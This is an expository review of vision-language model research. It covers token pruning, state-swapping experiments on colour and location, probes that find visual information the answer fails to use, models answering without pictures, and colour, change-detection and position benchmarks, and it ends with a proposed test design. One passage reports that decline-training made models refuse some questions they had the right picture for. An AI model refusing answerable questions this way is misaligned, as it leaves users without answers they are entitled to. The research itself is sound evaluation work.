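A vision-language model may pass hundreds of image tokens to its language model. Engineers remove some to save computation, which also tests, on a large scale, how much the answers depend on each part of the picture. *Bifocal* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten existing removal methods with its own. Random removal or simple averaging preserved most of the performance on general questions, but performance on reading text and locating objects was much harder to preserve.

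The next table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results as percentages of its performance with all its tokens. Bifocal is the researchers' own method. In the location tests, the model must draw a box around an object described in words.

| Method | Half the tokens kept, other tests / location | A quarter kept | 15% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bifocal | 98.4% / 98.3% | 94.9% / 90.2% | 89.0% / 67.9% |
| Nüwa | 97.6% / 97.2% | 93.4% / 85.4% | 86.7% / 58.0% |
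| VLM-Pruner | 97.4% / 94.0% | 90.3% / 49.1% | 77.8% / 9.5% |
| DART | 93.1% / 85.5% | 80.3% / 29.9% | 68.0% / 6.9% |

A good method can therefore remove half the tokens with little loss in performance. When only a quarter remain, performance on location depends heavily on the method, and the model also does worse on fine detail. At this level, Bifocal kept 98% of the model's accuracy on the general questions in GQA, but only 84% of its score on a text-reading test.

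Small objects are also easy to lose when tokens are removed. *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a method designed to keep a token for every object. When it kept 64 tokens, it sometimes missed objects that were very small or hard to distinguish from the background, and in one picture it kept grass but dropped a fence.

None of the 14 benchmarks in Yin and colleagues' comparison isolates colour, so the results don't show whether answers about colour worsened more than other answers.

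The location results also show how deletion can mislead. In an older model, LLaVA-1.5, the researchers kept 144 of the 576 image tokens and varied which ones. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area covered by the two boxes.

| Image tokens kept | Correct boxes |
|---|---|
| All 576 | 64.5% |
| 144 from the target object | 39.1% |
| 80 from the target, 64 spread evenly over the image | 55.0% |
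| 80 from the target, 64 blanks spread over the image | 56.6% |
| 80 from the target, 64 local averages spread over the image | 63.0% |
| 144 local averages, no original tokens | 44.6% |

When the researchers kept only the target's tokens, the model was poor at locating the target, even though they had used the correct box to choose those tokens. Filling the removed positions with blanks recovered 17.5 of the 25.4 points lost. Every blank held the same average of the whole image, so it contained no information specific to its position. Much of the damage therefore came from giving the language model an irregular set of positions, not from removing information about particular places. Local averages recovered most of the rest, so coarse information about the surroundings also helps.

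Removing tokens sometimes helps. When Bifocal cut LLaVA-1.5's tokens from 576 to an average of 192 per layer, the model's accuracy at locating objects rose to 111% of its usual level. The removed tokens may have held plenty of information that the model could not use well.

### Swapping colours inside the model

For more specific tests, researchers swap states between pictures that differ in one respect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran a vision-language model on pairs of pictures, such as a yellow banana and a blue one. They then put the states from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run at a middle layer and checked whether the answer changed to "yellow".

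Across nine models, replacing the states of all tokens changed 60% to 84% of answers from the colour in the picture to the object's usual colour. This follows almost by definition, because the rest of the computation is then the same as in the run with the yellow banana. Replacing only the image tokens changed 51% to 84% of answers, while replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2%. At the layers tested, most of the colour information that affects the answer is therefore still in the image tokens.

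No swap changed an answer the other way, from the usual colour to the pictured one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect works in only one direction, but they inserted only states from ordinary pictures, which had no unusual colour to transfer. Using pictures such as a blue strawberry, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) swaps states in both directions between runs where the model answers from the picture and runs where it answers from prior knowledge, so it can detect either change.

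Probes could decode the unusual colour about equally well whether the model answered correctly or not. When the model called the blue banana yellow, information about blue was available but did not determine the answer. Adding a direction calculated from the difference between the two kinds of picture raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points in three models. The gain is modest, but it suggests that some of these errors arise after the model has encoded the colour.

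### Swapping locations

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, traced location and colour through one computation. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of one, identified by its position relative to another. In their example, the question asks about the first square, which is red. A second picture has different colours, and the question asks about the third square, which is black.

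The researchers replaced the final token's state in the first run with its state from the second run, one layer at a time. Swaps before layer 20 left the answer red. Swaps at layers 20 to 22 changed it to blue, the colour of the third square in the *first* picture, so they had transferred a position without its colour. Swaps from layer 23 onward changed it to black, so they had transferred the colour itself. This may also explain why Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed at most 1% of answers by swapping only the last token, since they intervened around the middle of the network, perhaps before the colour had reached that token.

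Information about location extended well beyond the objects. Cui and colleagues trained probes to predict each square's place in the row from its tokens. When they applied the probes to the background, the predictions formed consistent strips lined up with the squares. Strengthening this location signal across all image tokens corrected up to 55% of the errors on ordinary photographs.

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) obtained similar results in *Who Is Left of Whom?* by swapping the positions of two objects. They asked which side of one object the other was on, then inserted image states from the swapped picture. The percentages show how often the answer reversed, averaged over all layers.

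| States replaced | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All image tokens | 62.9% | 69.1% | 51.2% |
| The objects' tokens and their row or column | 34.0% | 11.6% | 5.1% |

Replacing only the tokens around the objects left most answers unchanged, so the remaining tokens must have held enough information about the original positions to support those answers. A researcher who deleted a coat's tokens and saw no effect therefore could not conclude that the system ignores the coat.

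Song and colleagues also changed the represented locations of objects without changing the image tokens. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) had found that these models attach location information to the words that name objects. Song and colleagues calculated the average difference between the states of those words for different locations, for example left and right, and added it to swap the two objects' locations. At the most effective layer, this reversed 75.0%, 93.8% and 87.5% of the answers in the three models. Random changes of the same size had much weaker effects, so the reversals didn't come merely from disturbing the network.

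Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounding Isn't Knowing* that models need the approximate positions of two objects to judge how they relate, but not the exact edges of the boxes around them. An encoder could therefore pass tests of such relations at every location while keeping little fine detail.

These experiments show that a model's internal representations of colour and location can determine its answers, but none compares the centre of a picture with its edge. A test could use pairs of street scenes that differ only in the colour of one coat, placed at the centre in some pairs and at the edge in others. A researcher would swap the coat's tokens between the two images, then swap the tokens in larger and larger circles around it, and record when the reported colour changed. If a coat at the edge needed a much larger circle than one at the centre, its colour would be more spread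 out in the encoder's states. If swapping every image token rarely changed the answer at the edge, even though a probe could read both colours there, the model would be using colour less at the edge than at the centre.

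## What vision-language models report about their images

Probes, decoders and interventions need access to a model's internal states, which companies seldom give to outsiders for their leading models. But anyone can show such a model a picture and ask about it. If a vision-language model correctly names the colour of a coat at the edge of a street, that is some evidence that its encoder kept the colour, though the language model that produces the answer may have guessed. The language model may also answer wrongly because it fails to use information that the encoder kept.

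### From the picture to the answer

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that researchers were still testing in October 2026, follows the usual steps for processing an image. If a robot's camera takes a picture 3,360 pixels square and the software shrinks it to 840 by 840 to save computation, a name badge 40 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide. No later step can recover lettering that the resizing has blurred away.

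The encoder cuts the smaller picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 60 × 60 = 3,600 patches. A small network called the projector then combines each block of four neighbouring patch tokens into one vector that the language model can take as input. The language model therefore receives 900 image tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. A single token may have to represent the badge, its lettering and part of the coat. The tokens sample the picture evenly, so any difference between locations has to arise later.

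Some models cut a large picture into tiles. LLaVA-1.6 uses tiles 336 pixels wide, encodes each one separately and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture. If a coat lies across the border between two tiles, the encoder receives it in two pieces, and only the shrunken copy shows it whole. Such a system may do worse at some locations because of where the borders fall.

In both models the image tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, point out that the image tokens therefore can't adapt to the question. They are the same whether someone asks about the coat or the shop sign. The tokens of the question and the answer therefore have to get the colour from the right image tokens. The model then has to name the colour, and "red" covers many shades that its internal states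 may distinguish.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, directly compared what vision encoders represent with what the full system answers. They attached four encoders to the same language model, Vicuna, without changing the encoders' weights. For each encoder, they had the full system answer multiple-choice questions on six visual tasks, and also read the answers from the encoder's states without using the language model.

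In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and another has four, and the model has to choose which of the four matches the first. To read the answer directly from the patch tokens, the researchers compared the token at the first point with those at the other four and picked the most similar. For depth, they trained a small network to predict distances and compared the average predicted distances inside two boxes. They also asked the full system every question with a blank picture. The table gives the results for DINOv2.

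| Task | Random guessing | Read from the encoder | Answer in words | Answer with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Which object is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Which picture shares an art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
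| Which picture shows a different object | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

Fu and colleagues found that, on most tasks, the vision-language model did about as well with a blank picture as with the real one. They could still read the visual information after the projector and in most layers of the language model, so it had not been lost along the way. Adding learned vectors to the prompt helped only a little. On most tasks, retraining the language model helped more than retraining the projector or the encoder, so they conclude that the language model is the bottleneck.

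However, the comparison favours the direct reading, because the researchers gave it the positions of the marked points, whereas the full system had to find the lettered dots in the picture before comparing them. Some of the gap in the matching tasks may therefore come from difficulty reading the markings. The art-style task has no dots to find, so its gap can't be explained this way, but that gap is smaller.

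Veikherman and colleagues used over 6,000 photographs to study how often models answer wrongly about an object's colour, material or shape even though their internal states contain evidence for the right answer. Their probe applies the language model's final step, which normally ranks the possible next words, to each image token inside the object's box. If "yellow" ranks above the other colours for a car's tokens, the probe counts that as evidence for yellow. A simple classifier combines the results across layers.

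The probe found evidence for the right answer behind 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Since a probe can be wrong, the researchers also derived a lower bound by blurring or covering the object and running the probe again:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − P(probe finds nothing) / P(probe finds nothing after obscuring)

Both probabilities concern the pictures that the model got wrong. For example, if the probe finds nothing in 30% of those pictures, and nothing in 77% of them once the object is obscured, the lower bound is 1 − 0.30/0.77 = 0.61. The paper's lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

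The bound assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when the object is obscured. That could fail for colour. If the probe detects yellow from the shape of a banana, it will find evidence even when the states hold no colour, but it will find nothing when blurring hides the shape too. The bound would then be too high. A greyscale copy, which removes the colour and leaves the shape, would be a better check. The researchers also found that increasing the model's attention to the object corrected twice as large a share of the errors with evidence as of those without, which supports the main conclusion.

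*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tested whether encoders registered changes to pictures that hardly affected the models' answers. On 83 such samples, probes on the encoders of six models distinguished altered pictures from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy. The paper subtracts the rate at which answers changed from that accuracy and reports gaps of 0.66 to 0.71. If half the pictures were clean, guessing would score 50%, so the gap would exaggerate how much the encoders registered. A probe can also detect an alteration without finding what the question is about.

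Not every failure comes from the language model. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), probes on encoders recovered object counts and local structure well but rarely produced a completely correct answer about how colours were distributed. Those probes used averages over all the patches, which can hide small details. A model's answers can therefore reveal content that a probe misses. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five attributes that a model named correctly at least 93% of the time, although no probe exceeded 67% on any of them. Three of the five concerned small parts of a person, such as the hair, and averaging the tokens may have diluted the information about them.

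The wording of the question also affects what models report. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes an experiment that added an unexpected object, such as a disc, to chest X-rays. When models were asked to count the ribs, the share of replies mentioning the disc ranged from 0% for two OpenAI models to 70% for a Claude Sonnet model. When they were asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected, the range was 67% to 96%. The experiment used only about a dozen scenes, but the difference is large. A model's failure to mention a detail that nobody asked about is poor evidence that it didn't represent that detail.

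### Answers without a picture

Language models can also describe things that no encoder has passed to them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about pictures in 20 categories without supplying the pictures. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmarks, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates.

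The researchers then compared accuracy with and without pictures on six widely used tests. Without the pictures, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Lucky guesses account for some of this. On a test with four options, random guessing scores 25%, which is 31% of the accuracy of a model that scores 80% with pictures. The rest must come from the wording of the questions, general knowledge or earlier exposure to the test. In another experiment, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the questions of a chest X-ray test without its pictures. It beat both the leading models and radiologists on new questions from the same test.

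GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it the picture was missing and asked it to guess. Researchers who tell a model about the missing picture in a control test can therefore underestimate how many answers come from the question alone.

None of this proves that the models ignore pictures they do receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the picture, and labels some of the answers given with the picture as mirages. The paper treats this label only as a proxy, since a model may answer "red" without the picture because it guessed, and "red" with the picture because the coat is red.

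A blank picture is also an incomplete control. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used both blank pictures and real pictures of the right kind that didn't belong to the question. Across ten base models, the rate of unsupported answers ranged from 45% to 88% before special training and from 3% to 18% after it. The training eliminated unsupported answers for blank pictures but not for mismatched ones. It also made the models decline some questions when they had the right picture.

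How often a model chooses "unknown" can depend on how the picture was degraded or removed. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave models that option. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of questions when heavy noise degraded the picture, for 5% when the picture was blackened, and never when there was no picture. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose it under any condition. A definite answer is therefore weak evidence that the model got it from the picture.

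Vision-language models can answer from memory when a picture is familiar. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) finds that many models repeat the standard answer to a classic illusion even after the image has been edited to make that answer wrong. In *Illusions in Humans and AI*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) show an example where one arc really is longer than another, but GPT-4o and Qwen treat the difference as an illusion. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiments, the models that called a blue banana yellow made the same kind of error with colour.

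### Colour and layout

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models and a group of people on colour tasks. In the results below, Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering.

| Task | People | Gemini 2 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 92.0% | 82.9% | 77.6% | 76.3% |
| Comparing colours | 79.8% | 68.3% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
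| Estimating how much of the picture a colour covers | 59.6% | 58.0% | 44.4% | 47.5% |
| Counting the colours | 62.0% | 43.1% | 26.5% | 19.6% |
| Counting objects of a given colour | 81.3% | 38.8% | 33.0% | 34.0% |
| Reading figures in colour-blindness patterns | 94.0% | 60.0% | 66.8% | 28.7% |

The models came fairly close to people at recognising a colour but fell far behind at counting coloured objects. Counting is hard for these models in its own right, so the scores can't show whether they also keep colour at only a few places in the image.

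In a clearer test of colour precision, the model receives an image filled with a single colour and picks that colour's numerical code from several options. LLaVA-OV-72B scored highest, at 63.5%. Coarse sampling and the colour's location can't explain the errors, because every patch is the same. The states may represent the shade imprecisely, or the language model may be unable to match it to a code.

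Liang and colleagues also turned the pictures grey. Accuracy fell on most tasks, as expected if the models use colour, but it often rose on colour illusions and camouflaged objects, where colour misleads. In a separate test, they recoloured pictures for questions that did not depend on colour. A model passed an item only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine recoloured versions. GPT-4o passed 46.2% of items and InternVL2.5-78B passed 86.2%. This rule is strict, because a model that had a 95% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, would pass only 60% of items. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how 2026 models would perform.

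For layout, Fu and colleagues' depth task showed that distance information in an encoder may fail to reach the answer. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) tested whether a represented position can affect the answer in ten models. It added a direction for that position to the model's state at the word naming the object. In the model Janus, the measured effect on answers was 0.325. Using the wrong axis or an unrelated word had an effect of at most 0.03 in any model. Represented positions can therefore influence the answer, but only when they are attached to the word naming the object.

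### Detecting small changes

Asking a model to compare two almost identical pictures tests small details, and guessing helps less because the scene gives few clues to what has changed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such pairs for *DiffSpot* from web pages measuring 1,280 by 800 pixels. They altered one property of one element in the page's code, such as its colour, spacing or rounded corners, and kept the pair only if no pixel outside that element changed. Each model received 3,900 changed pairs and 500 identical ones and had to list any differences.

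| Model | Large changes found | Small changes found | All changes found | Identical pairs judged identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5% | 22.7% | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2% | 18.6% | 36.4% | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 21.8% | 31.2% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 30.5% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 9.6% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 100% |

The identical pairs are needed to interpret these scores. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct got all of them right because it rarely reported a change, while Kimi K2.5 reported changes in 12.8% of them.

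How often the models found a change depended heavily on which property had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0% of the changes that moved whole rows of text, but no model found more than 26.7% of the changes to a colour gradient. The number of changed pixels didn't predict which changes the models found. Zhang and colleagues conclude that what changed matters more than where it appeared, but they use "where" to mean the kind of website, not the position on the page. Their conclusion therefore isn't evidence that the models treat all parts of a picture equally.

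A model can also miss a change because of a failure after encoding. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, by replacing the picture with an unrelated one partway through that reasoning. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking detected the swap only 35.6% of the time, but 98.3% of the time when the new picture arrived in a separate turn of the conversation. The model could evidently tell the pictures apart, but when the swap came mid-reasoning, it mostly continued as if the first were still there. People's failure to notice the loss of colour at the edge of view may likewise arise at a late stage of processing.

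### Moving the target across the picture

Before researchers commonly ran such tests on vision-language models, they compared object detectors with human peripheral vision. In *COCO-Periph*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2024) altered a large set of photographs to keep only the texture-like information that a model of human vision predicts for objects 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees from the centre of gaze. Each altered photograph simulates one of these distances across the whole image. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector finds and places objects.

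| Detector | Original | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-FocalNet-Large | 58.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.7 | 29.4 | 19.9 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Faster R-CNN trained on altered photographs | 33.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 15.8 | 12.7 |

The researchers also asked ten people to look away from a target and say which of two photographs contained it. People could do this with the same accuracy as the standard detectors at eccentricities more than 5 degrees greater. Training Faster R-CNN on the altered photographs extended its range by nearly 5 degrees. An earlier paper, *Object Detection in Deep Neural Networks Differs from Humans in the Periphery*, found that such training helped detectors much more with locating objects than with identifying them.

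COCO-Periph measures how well a detector copes with images that have already lost detail, so it doesn't show whether the detector represents the edge of an ordinary photograph less fully than the middle. Testing that requires leaving the picture intact and moving the target. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) did this with vision-language models in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*. They arranged nine pictures in a 3 × 3 grid measuring 840 by 840 pixels and asked the models whether any of them matched a caption. For each of 10,000 captions, they placed the matching picture in each cell once.

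| Model | Worst cell | Best cell | Centre cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3n-E4B | 86.8% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 81.8% | 87.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.0% | 76.2% | 71.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 65.9% | 77.8% | 65.9% |

With 10,000 questions per cell, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, so chance can't explain these differences. But they don't follow the human pattern. Gemma3n did best in the centre, while InternVL3 and LLaVA-1.6 did worst there.

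The correct answer was always "yes", so a model that said "yes" to everything would score 100%, which makes the overall accuracy hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy that adds information about the whole picture to each image token. It raised LLaVA-1.6's average from 70.8% to 80.8% and reduced the variation between cells, but a greater tendency to say "yes" would also do both.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the unevenness to the language model, where, unlike in the encoder, image tokens can draw only on earlier ones. To rule out the encoder as the cause, they placed single pictures at different positions on a white background and measured how closely the encoder's features matched the caption. The match hardly changed with position. This is reasonable evidence that the encoder preserves a picture's general subject equally well at every position, but a caption seldom depends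 on fine detail or an exact shade. Each picture was also 280 pixels wide, so the experiment doesn't test small objects.

Where something appears in an image also affects when a model mentions it. According to *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025), models mention the content on the left first in 97% of cases when the prompt doesn't suggest an order. That alone doesn't mean they represent the left side better. If a reply has a length limit, details on the right may be missing only because the reply ended before the model reached them.

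### Designing a fair test

A better test would put the same coat at each position in a set of street scenes and ask the model for its colour each time. At every position, the coat should appear equally often in each of eight colours, including some that coats rarely have, so that guessing the usual colour would be right only one time in eight. Shifting the coat slightly around each position would keep the results from depending on whether it fits inside one patch or lies across several. Using two sizes of coat would help to separate a loss of fine detail from a loss of colour.

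With 1,000 pictures per position and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error of the difference between two positions is about 1.8 percentage points, so a real difference of 5 points would usually be detectable.

The controls should include a blank picture, a different street scene and the original scene without the coat, each with the usual question and a "can't tell" option. If the model still names a colour, the researcher can check whether it tends to name the same colours when the coat is present.

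The same pictures should then go through the encoder alone. A probe would predict the coat's colour from the individual tokens around it, not from their average, and would have equally many training pictures for each position. Reusing the same scenes at every position matters here too. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) warns that probes meant to detect a model's errors may respond to how cluttered a scene is, because models make more errors in cluttered scenes. Comparing the probe with the answer at each position gives four possible results:

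| Probe | Answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The encoder holds the colour, and the answer probably uses it |
| Right | Wrong | The encoder holds the colour, but the language model fails to use it |
| Wrong | Right | The probe missed the colour, or the model guessed |
| Wrong | Wrong | The encoder lost the colour or stores it in a form the probe can't read |

If the answers were worse at the edge and the probe was not, the encoder's content could still be uniform in colour.

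To test whether the model represents the scene *as* evenly coloured, the researcher could turn the outer part of some pictures grey, leave others intact, and ask separately whether any part lacks colour. If the model reported missing colour in 5% of the intact pictures and 6% of the grey-edged ones, its descriptions of a colourful scene would be no evidence that it had registered any colour at the edge. If a probe could still tell the two kinds of picture apart, the encoder would have registered the difference even though the model didn't report it.
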